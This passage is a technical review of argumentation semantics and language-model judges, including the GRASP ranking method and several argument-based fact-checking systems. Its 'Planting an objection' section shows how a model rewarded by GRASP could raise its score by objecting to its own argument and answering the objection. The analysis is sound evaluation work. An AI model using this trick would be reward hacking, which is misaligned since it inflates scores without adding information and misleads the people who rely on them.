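VAST borrows its approval methods from *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted to find a few coherent viewpoints that represent the participants in a discussion. In a real discussion of electoral reform in Canada, some people approved two comments that the researchers treated as conflicting, one that the existing system gives more stable government and one that proportional representation gives longer-lasting policies. This supports VAST's decision to let voters be inconsistent.

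Bernreiter and colleagues also ran simulations on 50 random graphs with ten preferred extensions each. For each graph, they chose five of the ten as "ground truths" and generated 20 noisy ballots around each of the five. Each method then selected three extensions, and its *recovery score* was the share of these that were among the five. All the voting methods beat the 50 percent that random choice would score on average. The experiment thus had an explicit evaluation metric and 100 ballots per graph, although Rossie and colleagues describe it as having no explicit metric and only 20 ballots per graph. They are right that it does not test the recovery of a single truth, since the five are rival viewpoints. As the ballots became noisier, some methods found extensions that represented the voters better than the original five did, so a method designed to satisfy voters can move away from the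 positions that produced their votes.

In both studies, all voters share one graph. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, consider people who disagree about which arguments attack which. Suppose one person thinks that A attacks B and B attacks C, another that B attacks C and C attacks A, and a third that C attacks A and A attacks B. None of their graphs has a cycle, but each of the three attacks has a majority, so the combined graph is a cycle of three. Chen and Endriss show that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Among rules that decide each attack separately and meet a few other basic conditions, only those that copy one person's graph can guarantee that an argument acceptable in everybody's graph stays acceptable in the combined one.

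Potyka and Booth provide some evidence on the weighted semantics that VAST leaves out. They simulated sources making claims about facts with two to four possible values. Each source was right with a probability between 0.5 and 1. Sources had a base score of 0.5, and claims had a base score of 0. With five sources, QE gave the true value the highest strength, or tied for it, in about 80 percent of cases where its strengths settled. With 25 or more, it did so in 99 percent.

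DF-QuAD never converged for networks with ten or more sources. When the program stopped it after 100 updates, the true value still ranked first or tied for first in 97 to 99 percent of cases. Updating in small steps made both rules converge for all the networks. These are good results, but they do not show that the semantics helped, because Potyka and Booth do not compare them with a simple count of the sources behind each value. Such a count would probably also do well when 25 sources are right three times in four on average.

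### Agents that look for arguments

The voters in these simulations judge a finished graph, whereas people in a real inquiry have to find the arguments first. Agent-based models simulate this search by giving each agent its own partial copy of a graph and letting agents exchange arguments. In their survey *Argumentative Agent-Based Models*, Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a consensus more likely to track the truth.

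One of their examples shows how a consensus can fail to do so. Zora and Woody are deciding whether people should be able to attend a workshop online. There are two arguments for it and two against, but each of them can remember only three. Woody knows both arguments for and one against, while Zora knows one for and both against. When Woody tells Zora the argument she lacks, she forgets the one she has known longest, which is an argument against. They now know the same three arguments, two for and one against, so they are likely to agree, although nobody has refuted anything.

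In *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, Borg, Frey and colleagues (2016) simulated 10 to 100 scientists exploring two or three rival theories. Each theory is a tree of arguments, and arguments in different theories can attack each other. A scientist explores one argument at a time, gradually discovers attacks on it and looks for replies. Every so often, the scientist counts the defended arguments in each known theory and switches if a rival is far enough ahead. A run counts as successful if no theory ends up with more scientists than the best one. This is a lenient standard, because with two theories even a random outcome would succeed at least half the time.

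Sharing information between research groups generally helped. Groups that shared nothing did worst, especially when all their members started on the same theory. Borg and colleagues also simulated biased scientists, who told other groups about their theory but hid the attacks they had found on it. Hiding attacks made success less likely when each group worked on a single theory, but made little difference when groups were mixed. This suggests that working alongside supporters of rival theories can partly make up for missing rebuttals.

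The model is less informative about truth, because its theories consist only of arguments, attacks and paths of discovery. Only a theory's place in the graph can therefore make it the best, and no experiment in the model could show that a well-defended theory is false.

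## A ranking method that measures how well arguments are defended

GRASP, which Misra and colleagues published in May 2026, ranks the arguments in a written debate only by their place in a graph, as Borg and colleagues' simulation did with theories. A language model scores how strongly each argument attacks every other, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a ranking. Misra and colleagues name reward models, which supply the rewards in training, as a future application, so it matters which arguments the formula ranks highest.

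### The update rule

Let W(i, j) be the score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly argument i attacks argument j. An argument k defends j by attacking one of j's attackers. The amount of defence, D(k, j), is the sum of W(k, i) × W(i, j) over all arguments i. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the program then repeatedly computes a new strength for each argument j:

- Attack on j: the sum of W(i, j) × (strength of i) over all arguments i.
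- Defence of j: the sum of D(k, j) × (strength of k) over all arguments k.
- New strength of j: (1 + β × defence) / (1 + α × attack).

At each step, a strength moves 90 percent of the way to its new value, until the strengths settle. The attack weight α is 1 and the defence weight β is 0.6. On the chain C → B → A, with both attacks at full strength, the results are:

- C has no attackers, so its strength is 1.00.
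- B has one attacker and no defender, so its strength is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50.
- A has B as an attacker and C as a defender, so its strength is (1 + 0.6 × 1)/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 1.07.

Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths settle on unique values if α and β are small enough for the graph. Their settings are far outside that range. In one of their debates, one argument has ten attackers with an average score of 0.685, so the proof would apply only if α were below 0.04. They regard the limit as a worst case, and the strengths did settle in all their synthetic test graphs.

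GRASP is a graded version of structural sufficiency, a test that an argument passes if each of its attackers is also attacked, even if those counterattacks are defeated. Suppose a fourth argument D attacks C, so that the chain is D → C → B → A. A is structurally sufficient because C attacks B, even though D defeats C. B is structurally sufficient too, although it attacks A. Grounded, preferred and stable semantics all accept B and D and reject A. GRASP comes closer to these semantics because it ranks A below B and D, with strengths of 1.07 for B, 1.00 for D, 0.63 for A and 0.50 for C.

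If every argument in a graph has at least one attacker, every argument is structurally sufficient. This is likely when a language model scores every pair of arguments, so the yes-or-no test would be of little use in that case.

### Planting an objection

In the three-argument chain, A outranks C, although nothing attacks C. An arguer could exploit this by raising a weak objection to their own argument and then answering it. For example, someone on a railway platform argues that the train leaves at 9:10 because the timetable gives that time. This argument scores 1.00. If they add that the timetable might be a joke, then answer that railways don't put up joke timetables, the original argument's score rises to 1.07, even though the exchange gives no new information about the train.

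Even if the objection attacks the claim with a score of only 0.2, the claim rises to 1.02. But the answer to the objection has to be strong. If nothing attacks the answers, and v is the total score of their attacks on the objection, the claim gains only if β × v is greater than 1/(1 + v). With β at 0.6, v must be above about 0.88.

Lowering β helps only partly. The code printed in the paper sets β to 0.25 by default, which gives the claim a strength of 0.83 after one objection and one answer. A second answer to the same objection raises it to 1.13. Strength has no upper limit. With β at 0.6, ten answers to one objection would give the claim a strength of 6.4.

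The trick is less straightforward when two claims attack each other, because an objection to one counts as a defence of the other. The table shows the strengths of two such claims when all attacks are at full strength and β is 0.6. As in the printed code, no argument counts as its own defender.

| What the first claim's side adds | First claim | Rival claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.62 |
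| An objection to its own claim and one answer | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| An objection to its own claim and two answers | 1.17 | 0.55 |

Answering the objection to the first claim once raises the claim's score, but the claim loses to its rival. With a second answer, it wins easily. A model rewarded with its own score would gain either way, while a model rewarded for winning would need to answer the objection twice.

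The result on the chain is an error by Misra and colleagues' own standard, because their synthetic tests require that an unattacked argument not rank below an attacked one. GRASP broke only 0.3 percent of the ranking conditions in those tests, but the tests did not include arguers trying to raise their scores.

The problem comes from two principles. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues, 2016) shows that no ranking can satisfy both. *Void precedence* requires every unattacked argument to rank above every attacked one. *Strict addition of a defence branch* requires an argument to rise whenever it gains an attacker together with an answer to that attacker. An argument that had no attackers before would therefore have to fall under void precedence but rise under strict addition. The older *categoriser* rule, which is GRASP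 with β set to 0, satisfies void precedence and gives A only 0.67 on the chain.

There is a case for the other choice. In *A parametrized ranking-based semantics compatible with persuasion principles*, Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2021) discuss *procatalepsis*, the rhetorical device of raising an objection to one's own argument and answering it. Their example is a car seller who mentions a diesel engine's weaker performance and the car's high price, then answers both points. GRASP would raise the score of the seller's main argument from 1.00 to 1.10. The device is useful for persuasion, and an argument that has survived objections may also deserve more trust than an untested one, but only if the objections came from somebody trying to defeat it.

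### How far the judges agree

The main evidence for GRASP is that different language models produce similar rankings with it. Five models wrote 7,000 short arguments on 50 debating motions, such as whether to break up dominant technology monopolies. In 50 debates, the models together wrote 40 arguments per debate without seeing earlier ones. In the other 250, a single model argued both sides in turn and wrote 20 arguments. Six judge models then either ranked all the arguments in a debate directly or scored each pair for attack so that the formula could compute the ranking.

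Misra and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of argument pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Method | Arguments written separately | Arguments written in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Direct ranking, with structural sufficiency explained | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| GRASP | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Two judges therefore order about 81 percent of argument pairs the same way with GRASP, and about two thirds with direct ranking. In a debate about police searches, GRASP ranked one argument first for five judges and second for the sixth, while direct rankings placed it from 5th to 20th. On average, though, judges agree less about the top arguments. Even with GRASP, two judges' top three overlap by only about half, which would matter if only the best argument earned a reward.

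The way GRASP treats defence probably contributes little to this agreement. Its rankings are almost the reverse of a ranking by total incoming attack, with a correlation of about −0.96. In one variant that rescales the attack scores, the correlation is −1.00 to two decimal places, and τ is still 0.60 to 0.61. Adding up the attacks on each argument would therefore have produced nearly the same agreement. The improvement seems to come mostly from replacing one large question with many small ones. A debate of 20 arguments has 380 ordered pairs, and random errors in their scores tend to cancel out.

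### Agreement and accuracy

Measurement researchers call agreement *reliability* and distinguish it from *validity*, which means measuring the intended thing. Ranking the arguments by their number of letters, for example, would give perfect agreement but would not measure their quality. GRASP is not meant to measure truth, and the experiment could not have tested whether it does, because questions such as whether to break up monopolies have no answer key.

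Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. GRASP's attack-scoring prompt is modelled on this task. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes worth about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that the votes of ten other judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

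Wrongly seeing a contradiction accounted for 51 percent of the errors on items that all nine models got wrong, although only 16.5 percent of Kohli's items were contradictions. If GRASP's judges have the same tendency, they will add the same false attacks to the graph, and their agreement will hide the problem. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so the error rates may be lower on clearer cases.

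A judge model can score consistently and still miss changes in the quality it is supposed to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judge models on texts with small edits, some of which changed only the style while others changed the quality being assessed. The judges scored 0.945 for consistency when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responsiveness when the quality changed. They often detected when a claim had become broader but largely missed when it had become more strongly worded. A judge with that weakness could give the same attack score to "this may fail" and "this will fail".

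The evidence from legal reasoning is less clear. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models and three human annotators scored how comprehensive an analysis was. The models' scores agreed with one another much more (0.41) than the humans' scores did (0.09), but each model's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. Because the annotators barely agreed, their average is a poor standard, and some of the mismatch may come from noise in their scores rather than from the models' errors.

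Misra and colleagues found that GRASP's scores do not match people's judgements of convincingness. They used 6,967 online debates in which people had voted for the more convincing side. They added up the strengths of each side's arguments and predicted that the side with the higher total had won. The predictions were right 49.3 percent of the time on the debates held back for testing, and the correlation between the difference in strength and the margin of victory was −0.009. They conclude that being well defended and being convincing are separate qualities.

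That conclusion is plausible, but the test supports it only weakly. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, supplied the attack scores instead of the six judges, so a poor graph could also explain the result. The side arguing against the motion won 59 percent of the debates, so always choosing that side would have beaten GRASP.

### Errors in building the graph

A better check on the attack scores uses debate pages where human editors had paired each of 152 points with a counterpoint. The models gave these counterpoints an average attack score of 0.76 against the points they were paired with, and gave other arguments on the same page an average of 0.38. A counterpoint scored higher than another attacker chosen at random about 83 percent of the time. It was the strongest attacker for only 23 percent of points, but the other 77 percent are not necessarily errors, because other arguments on the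 page may also be good objections.

The judges' attack scores are more similar than the graphs produced by keeping only strong attacks. Across debates, the correlation between two judges' scores was mostly between 0.55 and 0.95. But when Misra and colleagues graphed the debate on technology monopolies using only attacks scored above 0.6, the six graphs looked clearly different.

This is a serious problem for extension semantics, which treat each attack as either present or absent. Suppose two judges both give B's attack on A a score of 0.8, but the first gives C's attack on B 0.65 and the second gives it 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.6, the first judge's graph is C → B → A, and grounded, preferred and stable semantics all accept A and C. The second judge's graph loses C's attack on B, so all three accept B and C instead. GRASP ranks C first, A second and B third for both judges, with A scoring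 0.88 for the first and 0.83 for the second. Keeping the same ranking is an advantage of graded scores, although it doesn't show which judge is right.

In the monopoly debate, some judges gave a positive attack score to at least 95 percent of ordered pairs of arguments, while others did so for only 50 to 65 percent. With ten arguments on each side, only 53 percent of the pairs are between opponents, so the first group must have recorded attacks between most arguments on the same side, though many of these scores may be tiny. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) reports a similar problem. When a model simply labeled the relations, 17.75 percent of the attacks it found were between arguments by the same author. Using the probabilities the model assigned to each possible label reduced this to 7.17 percent.

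Ordinary conversation is harder still, because people often leave it unclear what they are replying to. *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on political discussions and a mystery game, and found that identifying the relations between arguments was the main difficulty. The language models it tested had only 12 to 14 billion parameters, so the best current models would probably do better. In one set of televised debates, human annotators marked only about 14 percent of the relations as attacks and the rest as supports. GRASP's judges score only attacks, so they would leave out most of the relations those annotators marked.

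Better models cannot remove all the uncertainty, because people disagree about the arrows too. Three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments as attack, support or neither for *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026). Their agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) points out that a mislabelled arrow affects every later step that uses the graph.

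Asking a model for the ranking that a formal semantics would give would avoid the need to draw a graph. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models from 2024, which read debates as plain dialogue and ranked the arguments. The researchers applied QuAD, the rule that DF-QuAD replaced, to human-drawn graphs of the debates, with every base score set to 0.5, and compared its rankings with the models'.

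With a simple prompt, the average rank correlation was 0.11. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 0.46 on 19 short debates and 0.35 on three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models also listed the attacks and supports more accurately when given examples. On the short debates, their F1 score, which combines the share of listed relations that are correct with the share of correct relations that they list, rose from 0.31 to 0.71.

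The models seem to have relied partly on the order of the conversation. Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments without changing the graph, which leaves QuAD's ranking unchanged. One model, Llama 3 70B, then had a lower correlation with that ranking, falling from 0.45 to 0.34 on the short debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Newer models may well match QuAD more closely, but a perfect match would only show that they can recognise well-defended arguments, because QuAD uses no information about which arguments are true when every base score is equal.

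Developers often use another language model to check a generated graph. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, October 2026) tested such a reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on graphs of 112 short texts that people had annotated. Bąba and Chudziak introduced one defect at a time, such as a missing field, a duplicate label or a cycle of supports. The reviewer found at least 96 percent of each kind of defect in at least one of three attempts. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on 6.2 percent of them changed when it was given the same input again. Some objections arose because it mistook an exception that blocks an argument for a premise that supports it.

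An ordinary program finds all these defects, never flags a correct graph and takes about a millisecond, compared with nearly three seconds for the reviewer. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend running exact checks first and using a language model only for what those checks cannot decide, such as whether the graph matches the text. The advice is sensible, but the study covers only one model and graphs of three to ten nodes. It also tested only defects in the graph's form, so it does not show how often a reviewer would notice an attack in the graph that isn't in the text.

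## Fact-checking systems that decide by argumentation semantics

Claims in fact-checking datasets have truth labels, unlike GRASP's debating motions. Several systems judge such claims by applying a semantics to arguments from a language model or to passages from the web. We can see what the semantics contributes by comparing each system with the same language model answering without it.

### Arguments written by the model

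Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced the ArgLLM system. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it. It can decline if it sees no valid argument. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these two.
2. The model rates how compelling each argument is, and the ratings become base scores. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence that it is true.
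3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength.
4. The system labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5, and false otherwise.

With one argument on each side and a neutral starting score, the semantics adds very little to comparing the two arguments' scores. The system accepts the claim exactly when the supporting argument scores higher, and QE would give the same verdict. If the claim instead starts at the model's confidence b, and b is above 0.5, DF-QuAD rejects the claim only if the attacker outscores the supporter by at least 1 − 1/(2b). That margin is about 0.29 for a confidence of 0.7 and 0.44 for a confidence of 0.9.

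One of the paper's examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scored 0.85, the attacking argument scored 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim's starting score was about 0.71, so the system would have accepted the claim even without the arguments.

The 2024 experiments used 500 claims from each of three datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and MedQA (medical exams). The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. ArgLLMs were comparable in accuracy to ordinary prompting, as Freedman and colleagues say, but seldom better. The best of four ArgLLM versions beat the best of three ordinary prompting methods in 6 of 22 combinations of model and dataset. On the medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85 percent of the time when asked directly.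 As an ArgLLM with one argument on each side, it was right 83 percent of the time if the claim's starting score was the model's confidence in it, but only 74 percent if the starting score was 0.5.

One of the ordinary methods prompts the model for its confidence in a claim and accepts the claim if that confidence is above 50 percent. Across the 22 combinations, starting from the model's confidence and adding one argument on each side raised average accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. More elaborate scoring may not help much, since Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* that prompting the model for its confidence worked better in ArgLLMs than considerably more complex methods.

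### More arguments and stronger judges

Two later systems write and score the arguments differently. In Ng, Jiang and colleagues' *MArgE* (2025), three small models each write up to three arguments about the claim, and the system joins these into one graph. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, scores the arguments, and DF-QuAD computes the result.

*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead scores arguments with a tournament. A judge model compares each supporting argument with each attacking one and picks the more persuasive. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from their wins and losses, turns the results into scores. ART averages these scores with the judge's direct ratings and then applies a formula like DF-QuAD's.

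The table compares both systems, each using one layer of arguments, with the model that did the scoring. Each direct figure is the better of the model's results with a plain question and with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning.

| Accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
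| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also scores the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked directly | 83.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| ART, with Llama 3.3 70B in every role | 79.4 | 75.8 | 69.0 |

Across all versions of MArgE, having GPT-4o mini score the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by an average of 13 points. Most of MArgE's accuracy therefore seems to come from GPT-4o mini's score for the claim. Compared with using GPT-4o mini alone, adding the arguments raises accuracy by 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, makes almost no difference on StrategyQA and lowers it by 4.5 points on MedQA.

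ART helped some smaller models. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.6 percent with ART and 70.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning. But the 70B model judged the arguments, and in every reported test with that judge, ART was less accurate than asking the judge directly. The judge also picks the more persuasive argument in the tournament, so a persuasive argument for a false claim can win.

MArgE tests whether duplicate arguments distort the result. One version merges arguments from different models when their meanings are similar. Merging lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points, although we might expect it to help because DF-QuAD counts repeated points separately. Perhaps several models making the same point is some evidence for it, or perhaps the program merged arguments that differed in important ways.

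Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with debates in which one small model defends the correct answer, another opposes it, and GPT-4o mini picks the winner. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o mini picked the correct answer in 84 percent of debates between Llama and Phi when Llama defended it, but in only 59 percent when Phi did. MArgE scored about 82 percent with the same two models. However, MArgE lets each model choose its side and never requires either to defend a false answer, so the comparison doesn't show that a formula resists misleading arguers better than a judge does.

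### Building the graph from retrieved passages

A model that writes its own arguments can use only what it already knows. Other systems first search for relevant passages and build the graph from those. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) treats each passage as an argument with a base score of 0.5. A language model decides whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and the system discards the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies which passages support or contradict one another, and each of these relations applies in both directions. QE computes the claim's strength, and the system accepts the claim if its strength is at least 0.5. If every passage is irrelevant, the language model answers from memory.

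In its own paper's tests, ArgRAG scored 89.8 percent on PubHealth, a set of public health claims, using GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages. The same model scored 83.8 percent without any passages and at most 67.0 percent with four other retrieval methods, also using ten passages. On RAGuard, a set of political claims with misleading Reddit posts among the evidence, ArgRAG scored 80.4 percent, compared with 73.7 percent for the best other retrieval method. Replacing QE with DF-QuAD or the Euler-based semantics made little difference. Leaving out the arrows between passages lowered accuracy, especially on RAGuard.

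Those other methods were weak baselines, since on PubHealth they made the model much less accurate than when it answered from memory. ArgRAG can avoid some of that harm by discarding irrelevant passages, a step that does not depend on the semantics. ArgRAG's equal base scores are a weakness when sources differ in quality, because a rumour starts with the same score as a careful report.

ArgCheck, a system presented at the EMNLP conference in 2026, takes sources into account. As Han and colleagues describe it, ArgCheck ranks sources by priority, uses grounded semantics to find acceptable evidence and passes the result to a language model for the final judgement. Their own system, Qlt-Arg, works in much the same way but uses numerical credibility scores:

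1. A language model labels each pair of passages as supporting, contradicting or neither.
2. A *decision model*, which returns scores for a fixed set of options instead of writing text, rates each passage's credibility. If two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. If their scores are equal, there is no attack.
3. The system computes the grounded extension of the resulting graph.
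4. A language model receives the claim, all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of the accepted ones, and gives the verdict.

In one example, the question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline says it did, but the article below it says the hole was a tear caused by vomiting. The decision model scores the article 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the article attacks the headline. A language model wrongly answered yes when it saw only the passages, but correctly answered no when it was also given the scores and the list of accepted passages.

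In this system, passages attack only passages with lower credibility scores, so the attack graph has no cycles. Grounded, preferred and stable semantics therefore accept the same passages, and the experiments cannot show which semantics is more accurate.

The grounded extension cannot contain two passages if one attacks the other, so it includes every passage only when there are no attacks and the semantics has no conflict to resolve. With ten passages, it included all of them for 73 percent of the questions in CONFACT (a dataset of conflicting web pages), 82 percent of the claims in AVeriTeC (real-world claims with web evidence), and 94 percent of the claims in DeepFact-Bench (a benchmark of research claims).

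### Results on factual claims

Han and colleagues' November 2026 comparison is the best evidence on these systems because it gives all the retrieval methods the same passages and uses a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The filtered version of Qlt-Arg applies the method only when the grounded extension excludes a passage. Otherwise, the language model answers directly from the passages. Qnt-Arg is a weighted method, used here with QE. In cells with two figures, the first is for five passages and the second is for ten.

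| Accuracy (%) | AVeriTeC | CONFACT | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no passages | 68.00 | 78.56 | 84.00 |
| Language model reads passages | 76.50 / 78.00 | 76.92 / 78.23 | 84.42 / 83.00 |
| Decision model reads passages | 79.50 / 80.00 | 75.94 / 76.27 | 86.50 / 86.00 |
| ArgRAG | 63.50 / 62.31 | 68.74 / 68.69 | 81.00 / 79.50 |
| Qnt-Arg | 75.00 / 76.38 | 70.38 / 69.51 | 86.00 / 84.00 |
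| Qlt-Arg, unfiltered | 75.88 / 77.89 | 79.05 / 80.33 | 81.00 / 82.00 |
| Qlt-Arg, filtered | 78.00 / 80.50 | 77.09 / 78.40 | 87.50 / 84.00 |

On AVeriTeC with ten passages, ArgRAG was almost 16 points less accurate than the language model reading the same passages, and also less accurate than the model given no passages. Adding estimated base scores and weights on the arrows raised ArgRAG's accuracy from 62.31 to 68.84 percent, still far below that of the model with passages. ArgRAG's earlier success therefore doesn't carry over to a setting where the model uses evidence well by itself.

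Qnt-Arg does better than ArgRAG in every setting, but it does worse than the decision model in all six and worse than the language model reading passages in four. It beats the language model only on DeepFact-Bench. So on factual claims, calculating a weighted strength usually gave worse results than letting a model read the evidence.

Grounded semantics looks better, though the best version depends on the dataset. Filtered Qlt-Arg scores highest on AVeriTeC with ten passages and on DeepFact-Bench with five. On CONFACT, the unfiltered version scores highest, and the filtered one is slightly less accurate than the language model with no passages. On DeepFact-Bench with ten passages, the decision model beats both versions. Choosing between them in advance would require labelled examples from the same kind of task.

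The differences are also small in absolute terms. Judging from the percentages, AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench each have about 200 claims, and CONFACT has about 611. On AVeriTeC with ten passages, filtered Qlt-Arg therefore got about five more claims right than the language model reading the same passages, and one more than the decision model.

### What the semantics adds to credibility scores

The filtered version helps isolate the effect of the semantics because it differs from simply reading the passages only when the grounded extension excludes something. With ten passages, this happened for about 36 AVeriTeC claims, and Qlt-Arg got about five more of them right. On DeepFact-Bench, it got about two more right out of 13. On CONFACT, it got about one more right out of 164, although that dataset consists of conflicting evidence, where the semantics should help most.

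Unfiltered Qlt-Arg got about 13 more CONFACT questions right than the language model reading the passages. About 12 of these came from cases in which the grounded extension included everything, so most of the improvement cannot come from rejecting less credible passages. Han and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with a gain of 8.54 points when the extension excluded a passage and 2.47 points when it did not. But they compare Qlt-Arg with the decision model, so the final answers come from different models. With the same language model giving both answers, the gain is about 0.6 points when the extension excluded a passage and about 2.7 points when it did not.

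They also tested what happened when they withheld some of the information from the final model on CONFACT, with ten passages and no filtering.

| Information given with the passages | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Credibility scores and list of accepted passages | 80.33 |
| Credibility scores only | 78.52 |
| List of accepted passages only | 76.72 |
| Neither | 78.23 |

Adding the list to the credibility scores raises accuracy by 1.8 points, or about 11 questions. Adding it without the scores lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, so the output of the semantics was useful only together with the scores. Resolving conflicts may account for little of the 1.8-point gain, because for most questions the list includes everything. Such a list still indicates that the system found no contradiction between passages with different credibility scores, which could help the final model. On the other two datasets,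 giving the same information in every case was worse than filtering, so the benefit may not generalise.

A simpler rule would be to discard any passage that a more credible one contradicts. Grounded semantics differs from this rule only through reinstatement, which restores a passage when the passages that defeated it are themselves defeated. Han and colleagues did not test the simpler rule, so we don't know whether reinstatement improves the results.

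Credibility scores can also cause the semantics to accept false claims. If a respected newspaper repeats an error that an obscure blog corrects, the newspaper's passage attacks the blog's, and the grounded extension accepts the error unless a more credible passage contradicts the newspaper. Full rebuttal fails here because no true passage attacks the false one. Qlt-Arg partly guards against this by showing the final model every passage, including the rejected ones.

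### Predicting who won

Han and colleagues also tested the systems on six datasets of debates and discussions, where the labels record outcomes rather than whether a claim is true. One dataset records which side gained more audience support in Oxford-style debates, and another records whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court. Two more contain debates with declared winners. The last two contain online replies that did or did not change somebody's mind and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles.

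For example, in a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, support for the motion rose by 19 points and opposition fell by 4. The correct label for "the For side wins" is therefore "true", whether or not sport should allow the drugs. A system could predict all these labels by learning what persuades audiences and judges.

The weighted method, Qnt-Arg, did best overall on these tasks. It generates arguments from each speaker's point of view, scores the arguments and the links between them separately, and sets the claim's initial score to a decision model's estimate. It then applies DF-QuAD.

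| Method | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two layers of arguments | 64.64 |
| Language model, asked directly | 74.38 |
| Language model, majority of five answers | 76.44 |
| Decision model, asked directly | 76.99 |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers of arguments | 78.41 |

Qnt-Arg's lead over the decision model is 1.42 points, or 31 of 2,186 cases. The Supreme Court dataset accounts for 22 of those cases, and there a majority vote of five ordinary answers scored 83.6 percent, against 81.0 for Qnt-Arg. On the Oxford-style debates, Qnt-Arg and the decision model both scored 60 percent.

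As with ArgLLMs and MArgE, much of the accuracy comes from the claim's starting score. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5, Qnt-Arg's accuracy fell to 74.75 percent, below that of the decision model alone. The arguments help mainly when the decision model is unsure. When that model's confidence was at least 80 percent, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors but introduced 33. In the remaining cases, it corrected about 39 more errors than it introduced, a gain of roughly 4 points.

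The calculation itself also appears to have helped, because DF-QuAD's fixed formula combined the numbers better than a language model did on this task. When the model made the final decision from the same arguments, scores and starting estimate, accuracy fell to 75.07 percent. With only the text of the arguments, it was 73.92 percent.

A weighted semantics probably suits these tasks better because the debate itself is the main evidence about who won, and the strength of a speaker's arguments directly affects whether the audience changed its mind. A strong argument counts for or against a factual claim only if its premises are true, which neither QE nor DF-QuAD can check. Better results on debates are therefore weak evidence that a weighted semantics would track truth, and the results on AVeriTeC and CONFACT are evidence against it.

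### Inspecting and contesting a verdict

The designers of these systems have a good reason to accept a small loss of accuracy. When a language model explains its answer, the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. In an ArgLLM, the verdict follows from the displayed arguments and scores by a calculation that anyone can repeat. A user who disagrees can change a score or add an argument and see whether the verdict changes. In one example, an ArgLLM rejected a true claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. After a user spotted the faulty reasoning and lowered the score to 0.5, the system accepted the claim.

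Freedman and colleagues prove that when the graph is a tree and the semantics is DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new argument on that side, never lowers the claim's strength. Doing either on the other side never raises it. An argument is on the claim's side if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks. A change can have no effect when another argument already has a strength of 1. QE satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee that rules this out.

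ArgRAG allows similar corrections. In one example, it uses three passages to give the claim that coffee improves cognitive performance a strength of 0.67. A user who knows that a supporting study is poor and the opposing study is good can lower the supporting study's base score from 0.5 to 0.1 and raise the opposing study's from 0.5 to 0.9. The claim's strength then falls to 0.46, and the system rejects it. The proof for trees does not cover this graph, because the passages attack and support one another in cycles.

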